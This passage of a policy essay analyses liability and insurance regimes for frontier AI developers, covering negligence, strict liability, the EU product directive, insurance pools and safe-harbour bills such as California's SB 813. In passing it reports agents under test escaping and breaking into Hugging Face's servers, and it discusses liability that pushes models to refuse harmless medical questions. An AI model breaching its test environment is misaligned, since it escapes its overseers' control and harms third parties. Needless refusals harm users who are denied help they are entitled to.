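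Departing from an industry standard is also strong evidence of carelessness, even if the standard is voluntary. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this already gives legal weight to documents like the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST. The White House Accord could gain some legal weight in the same way. If five of its signatories isolate their test environments properly and the sixth doesn't, a victim's lawyer can cite the five as evidence that the sixth was careless.

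Following common practice is not a complete defense. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the tugboat had no working radio. Most tugboats had no radio either, but the court found that a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

Negligence law can therefore cover conduct that publish-and-follow laws miss. The hypothetical developer with the nine-in-ten threshold for cyberattacks complied with its own framework, so an attorney general could do little about it. A jury could still find the threshold careless, particularly if a competitor used two in ten, but it could consider this only after the model had hurt somebody.

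### Where negligence falls short

Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), argues that courts ask too narrow a question. If a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have built or released the model at all. A developer that took every established precaution would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that its guardrails were unlikely to hold.

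After the first precaution, $20 million in expected harm remains. If the developer earns $15 million from the release and nobody else benefits, society loses $5 million on balance. But a careful developer owes the victims nothing under negligence, so it releases the model anyway.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates the courts. In 2014, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for deciding to sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, a defense that would probably infuriate a jury.

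He is persuasive about models that are plainly too dangerous to release. Weil's criticism is stronger when a model is useful to millions of people but carries a small chance of disaster, because a judge may well hesitate to second-guess the decision to release it at all.

The plaintiff also needs evidence, and the company holds most of it. A court can order the company to hand over its logs and test results, but only if the lawsuit survives long enough to reach that stage, and the victim must first know whom to sue. Someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI model may never learn that a model was involved. Expert witnesses may also have conflicts of interest. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent evaluators used to work for frontier developers and may still own shares in them.

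Misuse by other people makes causation harder to prove. If a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, the developer will blame the criminal. Courts increasingly excuse a defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and a developer can't easily claim surprise about a danger described in its own safety framework. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability would be bad for society, and Congress gave the gun industry broad protection in 2005. States could easily differ in how they treat AI developers. The victim may also have to show that the criminal couldn't have done the same thing with another company's model.

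### Strict liability: paying however careful you were

If a neighbor's pet tiger bites you, the neighbor has to pay for the harm even if the cage was secure. The law imposes this strict liability on a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. Weil wants it to cover frontier AI development too.

A strictly liable developer would count the remaining $20 million in expected harm as its own cost, and would abandon a release that earned it $15 million. Nobody in government would have to work out which precautions the developer should have taken, which is an advantage because developers understand their models much better than judges or regulators do. Weil also thinks the worry that liability would hold back innovation is exaggerated, since expected damages would deter a release only when they came close to its benefits.

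American courts probably won't impose strict liability on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they are unlikely to do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful. They also rarely apply strict liability to common activities. Weil replies that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. But Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to build models with dangerous abilities, which would weaken Weil's argument over time.

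A legislature could settle the matter. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a model bill that any state could adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause a catastrophe, which the bill defines as any of the following:

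- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

The bill uses a training threshold of 10^26 operations, though a state could change it. Victims could claim the full amount from any frontier developer whose work contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. Cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that only use the model would not be liable under the bill, and a developer could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers currently use such contracts against smaller companies that have little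 ability to test or fix the model.

Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Deaths and injuries count toward the thresholds if they occur within twelve months, even in unrelated events. Even so, a family suing over one death would apparently have to prove that the same developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths.

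The bill would also not help Hugging Face unless a court counted its servers as critical infrastructure. It leaves existing law in place for smaller harms, so a victim of a $900 million cyberattack would still have to prove negligence.

### What would strict liability discourage?

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer pays for all of a model's harm under strict liability but doesn't receive all of its benefits. In the earlier example, a release earns $15 million and causes $20 million in expected harm. If it also gives users and the public $30 million in benefits that they don't pay for, it is worth $25 million to society, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it because the expected harm exceeds the developer's earnings.

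Liability would also affect how models behave after release. For example, a model might answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, the developer has a strong reason to make the model refuse to answer anyone, including worried parents. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

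Weil would rather subsidize the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about any particular answer, because a developer with a large grant still gains by refusing the question about medicine. To change that decision, the government would need to pay for specific useful abilities in specific situations, and it's hard to imagine an agency doing that well.

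The institute's bill avoids much of this problem because it covers only catastrophes. Few developers would withhold medical advice for fear of a hundred deaths, although the twelve-month count might worry a company with hundreds of millions of users. The objection applies more strongly to tools that find flaws in software, which both attackers and defenders want. A strictly liable developer might withhold such a tool from many people who would use it to repair their systems.

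If a harm would be large enough to bankrupt the developer, strict liability gives the developer no reason to make it smaller. Under a negligence rule, the developer would still have a reason to take extra care, because doing so could win the case.

### Does liability make developers avoid looking for dangers?

If a company tests its model and finds a problem, plaintiffs in a later lawsuit could use the test report as evidence that the model was capable of causing the harm and that managers knew this, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan compares this to litigation over toxic chemicals, where manufacturers had similar reasons not to investigate. He finds it particularly troubling for AI because society depends on developers to discover most of the risks.

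For illustration, suppose that careful test records would raise a plaintiff's chance of winning $200 million from 30% to 60%. Keeping those records would then raise the developer's expected damages from $60 million to $120 million. Good records can also help a careful developer prove that it took care. But a developer that suspects its test results will look bad has a reason to run fewer tests, or to ask its engineers to discuss the results by phone rather than in writing.

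Strict liability strengthens a developer's incentive to keep records in one way and weakens it in others. Evidence of carelessness matters less because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, although it can still increase punitive damages. But the developer can no longer avoid liability by showing from its records that it was careful, and the victim can still use them to prove that the model caused the harm.

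A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do, and those logs may later link the model to a cyberattack. If the company publishes the model's weights instead, there may be no logs, and victims will struggle to show which model the attacker used. Both kinds of liability therefore reward the riskier release, though under negligence the company at least has to consider that a jury might find the release careless.

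Legislatures could reduce this advantage by increasing the damages for developers that didn't test for the danger. In the invented case, doubling the damages would give a developer without records a 30% chance of losing $400 million. Its expected cost would be $120 million, the same as for the developer with good records, so avoiding the tests would no longer reduce what it expects to pay in damages. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages of this kind for developers that fail to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or that don't hire independent investigators. He also suggests them for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used.

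The last suggestion would act almost like an automatic safety standard, since one company's good practice would expose all the others to financial risk. Like other standards based on industry practice, it could also favor rich developers. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove developers' incentive not to investigate their risks. He concludes that the law must require them to investigate and give independent parties the power to check.

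### Making harm easier to prove

The law can ease victims' burden of proof without imposing strict liability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without having to understand the software. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence claims against AI developers. If a model clearly malfunctions, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was careful.

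He suggests that a model malfunctions when it does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or when it violates a clear expectation of safety. Agents that break into another company's servers meet the first test, so Hugging Face could reach a jury before seeing any of OpenAI's internal logs.

One drawback is that plaintiffs who need less evidence may uncover less of it, and lawsuits are one way the public learns how a company behaves. Early cases suggest that plaintiffs will look for it anyway. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Allegations like the family's can increase damages, which gives plaintiffs a good reason to look for supporting evidence even when the law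 doesn't require it.

Courts have also relaxed proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In 1962, a federal appeals court ordered a ship's owner to pay full damages after the captain did not search for a crew member who fell overboard. The man had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, so a search might well have failed. A court could be similarly lenient with the victim of a cyberattack if the AI developer had ignored obvious safeguards, though victims can't rely on this.

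#### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or its causal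 role is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption for withheld evidence is probably the most useful, since it puts a company that withholds evidence at a disadvantage. It is less clear what happens when a company has no evidence to disclose because it never ran the test. The presumption about safety rules gives plaintiffs another way to use a minimum standard in a private lawsuit, although courts will have to decide which duties in the AI Act count as product safety rules.

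The directive has large gaps for frontier AI. It compensates individuals, not companies, and doesn't cover property used only for work, so Hugging Face would get nothing. It also concerns products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it is a poor fit for a prototype that escapes during a test. In most cases, a manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and frontier developers are likely to use that defense often.

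In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It concerned fault-based claims, which businesses can bring too. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 because it expected no agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the national law of each member state. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how hard it already is to decide which country's law applies when the developer, the company using its model and the victim are all in different places.

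| Route to compensation | Must the victim prove carelessness? | What else must the victim prove? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Yes | Duty, causation and damage | Existing law in every US state |
| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule | Not with separate evidence | A clear malfunction, as well as duty, causation and damage | Proposal |
| EU product liability | No | Defect, causation and damage, with presumptions to help | Applies from 9 December |
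| Future of Life Institute's bill | No | That a frontier model caused harm above the catastrophe threshold | Model bill |

American product liability law could offer something similar to the EU's approach, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. California made a smaller change with a 2025 law that prevents defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously.

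### Too late, or nobody left to sue

Compensation often comes years after the harm. Most cases settle before a judgment, as five suits against Character.AI and Google over chatbots and teenagers did in January 2026. A settlement pays the victims, but other developers don't learn from it what reasonable care requires.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas draws a different conclusion from this uncertainty. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he thinks AI norms are still too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, and that a patchwork of state liability rules would hurt smaller developers. His concern about the patchwork is reasonable, but if courts wait for settled norms, victims will bear the losses in the meantime and developers will have less reason to agree on any.

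Some harms never produce a workable lawsuit. If AI-generated lies distort an election, no individual voter has a claim for damages. If a catastrophe destroys the courts or kills everyone, nobody can sue. A developer that cares only about money has no more to lose from extinction than from bankruptcy.

Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a thousand near misses happen for each one. Each near miss should cost the developer an extra $1 billion, which a large company can pay. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, each should cost $100 billion, which would bankrupt nearly any company. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if near misses are rare, and that governments might then need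 to approve models before release.

Nobody knows how many incidents like the Hugging Face breach to expect before a catastrophe, so a court would largely have to guess the right amount of punitive damages. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. If Hugging Face could prove $5 million in losses, punitive damages would normally stay below $50 million, far less than $1 billion. The Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't cover near misses, since it applies only after a catastrophe.

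Open-weight developers can't take back a published model, so strict liability could make them pay for what strangers do with it for as long as copies exist. The bill limits this liability to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of release. The time limit helps, but the foreseeability limit may not help much. Developers know that people can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a court might consider almost any misuse foreseeable.

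Five years of liability might deter some companies from publishing their models' weights. That would be good if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but bad if equally capable models were already public, because withholding it would then do little to reduce the danger and would deprive independent researchers of a model to study. A jury in a negligence case can consider that difference. Under the bill, liability depends only on whether the released model caused the catastrophe, although a victim might struggle to prove this if the attacker could have used another model.

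## Insurance, and liability protection for developers that comply

A court can order a developer to pay for all the harm its model causes, but the developer can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof", and even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

If a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm, the expected harm is $50 million a year. But the developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, so its own expected payout is only $5 million a year. A precaution that cost $20 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm to society by $25 million a year but save the developer only $2.5 million, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't take it. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the developer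 would run out of money whether or not victims had to prove fault.

One reform is to have a party with money, usually an insurer, cover a developer's liabilities. Another protects developers from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. The two can easily conflict, because insurance depends on the threat of lawsuits, which legal protection reduces.

### Which developers could pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) roughly estimates that commercial insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in AI insurance but did not fund the research. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay $20 billion themselves, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money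 from investors.

Those judgments date from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the company was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A high valuation does not guarantee that the company could pay victims, because it reflects the profits investors hope for, and a disaster caused by the company's own model could wipe out much of it just as the claims arrived.

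To his own surprise, Trout concluded that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident. He gives more weight to the race for market share, to founders' overconfidence, and to the fact that safety research benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. His evidence for the race is fairly thin, and includes news reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. If he is right, requiring developers to hold more money will change little by itself, and the case for insurance depends on what insurers make developers do.

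### Finding the rest of the money

A legislature could require every frontier developer to buy liability insurance. Each developer would then pay for its risk through yearly premiums, while it was still solvent, and careful developers should pay less. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure itself against damages it could never pay.

The table divides the $500 billion cost of the catastrophe by who could pay it. It assumes that the insurance comes on top of the developer's own assets and excludes the insurer's overheads and profit.

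| Part of the harm | Who could pay | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| First $50 billion | The developer, until it is bankrupt | $5 million |
| Next $20 billion | A commercial insurer | $2 million |
| Last $430 billion | Nobody | $43 million |

Even the largest commercial policy would raise this developer's yearly cost only from $5 million to about $7 million, while the expected harm is $50 million. It would make much more difference to a small company. If a start-up worth $1 billion posed the same danger, its cost would rise from $0.1 million to $2.1 million.

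Proof of funds is a simpler requirement than insurance. The developer would have to show that it holds a minimum amount of assets before it trains or releases a frontier model. Trout notes that economic theory supports conflicting conclusions about which requirement is better. Asset requirements may work better when precautions mainly make an accident less likely, and insurance may work better when they mainly limit the damage. Frontier developers need both kinds of precaution. In practice, asset requirements also shut out a careful newcomer that could pay an insurance premium but doesn't have billions in assets.

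Weil's proposal of punitive damages for near misses would collect some of the money before a catastrophe. If this developer's models cause a near miss once every ten years on average, a charge of $450 million each time would cover the $45 million a year in expected harm that it would otherwise not pay for. The developer would have to pay the charge itself, at least in California, where insurers are not allowed to cover punitive damages. That helps deterrence, but the charge would not work against a start-up with $100 million, which could not pay it.

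Trout has proposed elsewhere that the government act as insurer of last resort for the harm that nobody else covers, and charge developers a premium based on their risk. The premium here would be $43 million a year, which the government could spend on safety work. This amounts to a tax on risk, which Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, consider impractical because nobody can measure AI risk in advance. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000, the right premium would be $430 million, and current evidence can't show which premium is right. This objection is serious, but it also applies to private insurers, who have to estimate the same risk.

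### The insurer as a regulator

Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to make its customers safer outweigh this effect.

Before covering a developer, an insurer can send engineers to inspect its test environments and ask how its staff respond to alerts. It can charge more if agents under test could reach the internet, make the developer pay the first part of any claim, and require certain practices as a condition of the policy. If OpenAI had held a policy that required it to stop a test after a serious alert, its staff would have known on 27 June 2026 that the company might lose its cover if they continued.

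Strict conditions create a problem for victims, because an insurer can refuse to pay them when the developer has broken the policy's terms. Under Britain's compulsory motor insurance, the insurer must generally pay the victim even if the driver broke the policy's terms, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. A compulsory scheme for AI would need a similar rule.

Some good evidence that such requirements work comes from oil and gas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studied a Texas rule that required producers to buy a form of insurance, so they could no longer escape cleanup costs by going bankrupt. Small producers' environmental record improved substantially, and much of their output moved to larger companies with better records. The effect on AI would be less certain, because insurers can learn from the histories of thousands of oil wells but have no losses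 from an AI catastrophe to study. A similar shift toward larger companies in AI would also confirm the fear that safety rules protect the industry's leaders.

Insurers can fail as regulators too. They may underprice a risk to win customers, or accept a completed checklist in place of real precautions. Some have also helped companies avoid finding out what went wrong. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) describes how cyber insurers often send a hacked customer to lawyers first. The lawyers may discourage the technical investigators from writing a full report, because lawyers for people harmed by the hack could obtain it. For an AI developer, this would worsen the problem of missing records.

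The policy limit also weakens an insurer's incentive to promote safety. An insurer that covers the developer for $20 billion loses the same amount whether a catastrophe costs $20 billion or $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to demand precautions that would only reduce damage beyond $20 billion. And if victims can't sue, the insurer has no claims to pay. Weil and Arnold argue that insurance can't replace liability, because a law can force a company to buy a policy, but the premium won't reflect harms for which the company isn't liable.

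Trout wants an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophes and encourages a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. He thinks an ordinary mandate, under which many insurers compete to cover every kind of AI accident, would be the wrong design. His mandate would ban "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to cover only itself, because the company would still bear its own losses. A single insurer could afford its own safety research and would not have to lower its standards to keep customers. But a mutual's owners would be the same few developers it was supposed to discipline, so its independence would depend on how it chose its managers and inspectors.

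### Nuclear power's insurance pool

The closest precedent is probably American nuclear power. When companies began building reactors in the 1950s, insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a disaster could cause. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore combined $60 million of private insurance with up to $500 million from the government, and limited the industry's total liability.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with an industry pool. Reactor operators now buy $500 million of insurance for each site from a group of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million, so the system has worked for an accident of moderate size.

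A pool like this gives each operator a financial interest in its neighbors' safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry also founded a mutual insurer and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect and rate plants. The insurer takes the institute's work into account. American plants became considerably more reliable over the following decades, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects every plant, tightened its rules in the same period, so it's hard to know how much the insurers and the institute contributed.

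The American pool would cover only a small part of the cost of a severe accident. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, almost $190 billion at the time and more than ten times the size of the pool. Japan's taxpayers and electricity customers have covered much of it.

An insurance pool for AI developers would face two problems that the nuclear industry largely avoided. Most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. OpenAI would be much less willing than those utilities were to let a competitor such as Anthropic inspect its unreleased models, so the pool would need outside inspectors. Reactors also seldom fail together, whereas AI developers use similar training methods, so the same flaw could cause losses at several of them in one month.

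### What insurers cover and exclude

In 2025 most AI developers relied on general business insurance policies that hardly mentioned AI. One common type covers professional errors, such as an AI agent introducing a bug into a customer's software. Another covers physical injury and property damage, and some cyber policies might pay if an AI agent made a data breach worse. Trout reports that insurance brokers generally expected these policies to cover the harms seen so far, such as chatbots inventing facts. American courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is ambiguous.

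Insurers have begun to specify whether their policies cover AI. In November 2025, the trade press reported that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A few insurers instead sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI product such as a chatbot performs badly.

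Frontier developers had little insurance compared with their risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

Insurers offered hardly any cover for catastrophes. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout for any single claim. Insurers therefore decline to cover many of the disasters that a minimum safety standard is meant to prevent, and a mandate would have to create a market for this cover almost from nothing.

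### Dean Ball's bargain

A safe harbor works in the opposite way, by reducing the liability of developers that meet a standard. The best-known design comes from Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, doubted that a central government regulator could keep up with the technology, and he worried that every interest group would lobby it. He proposed the following arrangement:

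1. A legislature authorizes a government body to license private organizations that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each organization publishes technical standards for safety and security, and developers decide whether to join one.
3. The organization audits its developers about once a year and certifies those that meet its standards.
4. Nobody can sue a certified developer for harm that results from a customer's misuse of its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
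5. The organization can withdraw a developer's certification. The government can revoke the organization's license if it ignores violations, and every developer it certified then loses its protection.

Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which aren't liable when a customer defrauds someone by phone. The comparison is somewhat convincing for a model that helps a criminal write a polite email, but less so for one that finds the flaw in a bank's software and writes the attack, because a telephone doesn't supply the skill that the crime requires.

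Ball's proposal is narrower than its critics sometimes assume. It leaves developers liable if a model escapes from a test and harms other people, a case he discussed more than a year before the Hugging Face breach. Under it, OpenAI would have had no protection from a lawsuit by Hugging Face. Ball also suggests that the protection could end, or shrink to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, once the harm passes a threshold such as $500 million.

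The rule that all of a certifier's customers lose liability protection when it loses its license should discourage developers from choosing a lax certifier. But if one organization had certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once. Officials might hesitate to do that even if the certifier deserved it.

### What became of the shield in SB 813

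California came close to trying a broader version. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813, which eventually became a law on AI auditing. The version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have given developers that met voluntary standards "certain legal protections", in the words of his office.

Under the March 2025 version of the bill, nobody could win damages for injuries or property damage caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, except for intentional misconduct. The defense protected businesses that used the model as well as its developer, and it applied even when no customer had misused the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars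 on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. Ball's exception for recklessness would have limited at least the developer's protection.

The rules for certifiers were also weak. The attorney general would approve each certifier's plan but could not change it, and the certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

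The shield then shrank in stages:

- **April 2025**: McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, which means that a court assumes something until somebody produces evidence against it. As the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) puts it, courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had "exercised reasonable care".
- **January 2026**: The bill had a new state commission, but a Senate floor analysis lists no protection from lawsuits among its provisions. The industry group TechNet complained that the scheme now lacked "clear incentives".
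- **July 2026**: McNerney accepted an amendment that made an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.
- **August 2026**: Further amendments removed the commission and the state standards it was supposed to write, as the software industry group BSA noted with approval. The July clause had referred to audits under those standards.

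In under eighteen months, California went from near immunity for compliant developers to treating compliance as one piece of evidence. TechNet's complaint was fair, since a developer that gets no protection has less reason to volunteer for an audit. But courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when they opposed the original bill.

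### How much protection is compliance worth?

Stronger liability protection attracts more developers to a standard but gives them less reason to exceed it. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in damages, and certification would cost it $6 million a year. A precaution beyond what the standard requires would cost $5 million and reduce its expected damages by $10 million. The table compares three levels of protection, using invented percentages for how much each reduces the damages.

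| Protection for a certified developer | Assumed cut in damages | Gain from certification | What the extra precaution saves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | 100% | $34 million | Nothing |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 40% | $10 million | $6 million |
| Compliance as evidence | 10% | −$2 million | $9 million |

With full immunity, the developer is eager to get certified but does no more than the minimum. If compliance is only evidence, the developer would still take the extra precaution but has no financial reason to get certified. The presumption looks best here because it gives the developer reason to do both. A slightly weaker presumption or a more expensive precaution might leave the developer with reason to do only one.

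SB 813's presumption was probably worth less than 40%. In a negligence case, the victim already has to produce evidence that the developer was careless, and under the bill, any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption would defeat it. Most victims with a decent case could have overcome it. For a presumption to matter, a legislature would have to require strong evidence to overcome it, which would bring the presumption closer to immunity.

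Supporters of the bargain value predictability. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the original bill for rewarding cooperation and early action instead of relying on litigation. This argument has some merit, because a jury decides years later whether a precaution was good enough, and a developer would rather know in advance. A liability shield can also improve safety overall if it persuades careless developers to adopt a decent standard they would otherwise ignore.

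Whether the standard is decent depends on who writes it. Under Ball's plan, several certifiers would compete for developers' business. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that competition would tempt certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients, and that immunity would turn the standard into a ceiling on safety. The committee offered no data, but there is some from London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which Ball has cited as a model. Companies on AIM must hire a private adviser to vouch for them, and these advisers compete for clients. *Post-Listing Performance and Private Sector Regulation* (Gerakos, Lang and Maffett, 2013) found that AIM companies gave investors worse returns and failed more often than comparable companies on traditionally regulated exchanges. The parallel isn't exact, since AIM was created for young and risky companies and no comparison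 can fully correct for that. But bad certification is harder to avoid in AI, because investors choose which shares to buy, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack have no say in who certified the model.

Certifiers would be more careful if they risked losing more than next year's fees. The law could make each one post a large bond, for example $200 million, which would go to victims if it had certified a developer that plainly fell short of the standard.

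Weil and Arnold call it historically unusual to grant a safe harbor for measures as light as transparency and outside assessment. American law has a few safe harbors. Since 2018, Ohio businesses that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework have had a defense against some data breach lawsuits. Federal approval shields the makers of certain high-risk medical devices from many state lawsuits, but the Supreme Court noted in 2008 that the Food and Drug Administration spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. A yearly audit by an organization the developer chose would be weak grounds for similar protection.

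A liability shield for certified developers also undermines any insurance requirement. If certification blocks half the claims, the insurer's expected losses fall by half even if the model is as dangerous as before, and the insurer has half as much reason to carry out inspections. A state that wanted both reforms could limit the shield to punitive damages, as Connecticut did for data breaches in 2021. Certified developers would be protected from the least predictable awards, while victims would still get compensation and insurers would still have a financial reason to check how dangerous the model is.

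## Which regulator acts, over whom, and with what resources

Public officials are responsible for reading incident reports, judging safety frameworks and asking a court to halt a model. To do this, they need enough skilled staff, access to the models, and legal authority over the developer.

### The offices that exist

CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, gets $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate audit of one developer costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's budget would pay for ten such audits at most.

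| Body | Main work on frontier AI | Resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests models before and after release | $10 million a year | None of its own |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests models and researches safeguards | About $80 million a year, going by the AP's comparison | None of its own |
| AI Office (EU) | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Strong, through the European Commission |
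| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | A general disaster agency | None of its own, but the attorney general can sue |

Legal power over frontier AI developers and the technical expertise to evaluate their models are mostly held by different governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but Britain has no frontier AI law for it to enforce. California has such a law, SB 53, but it created no team to test models, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, also handles wildfires and earthquakes. The EU comes closest to having both, but some of its AI Office's staff work on promoting AI research and adoption, and in 2025 the office offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with evaluating models.

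CAISI has also been unstable this year. Its new director lost the job within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since then. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most proposals still call it CAISI.

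In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the AP that the center might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money.

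Both could happen, but the supervisors also keep changing. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that by 23 November Cairncross was leaving and Jay Clayton was standing in for him. Clayton was already director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force. It is hard to see how a small testing office with no permanent head could insist on an unwelcome result under these conditions.

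### A compulsory test that lapses

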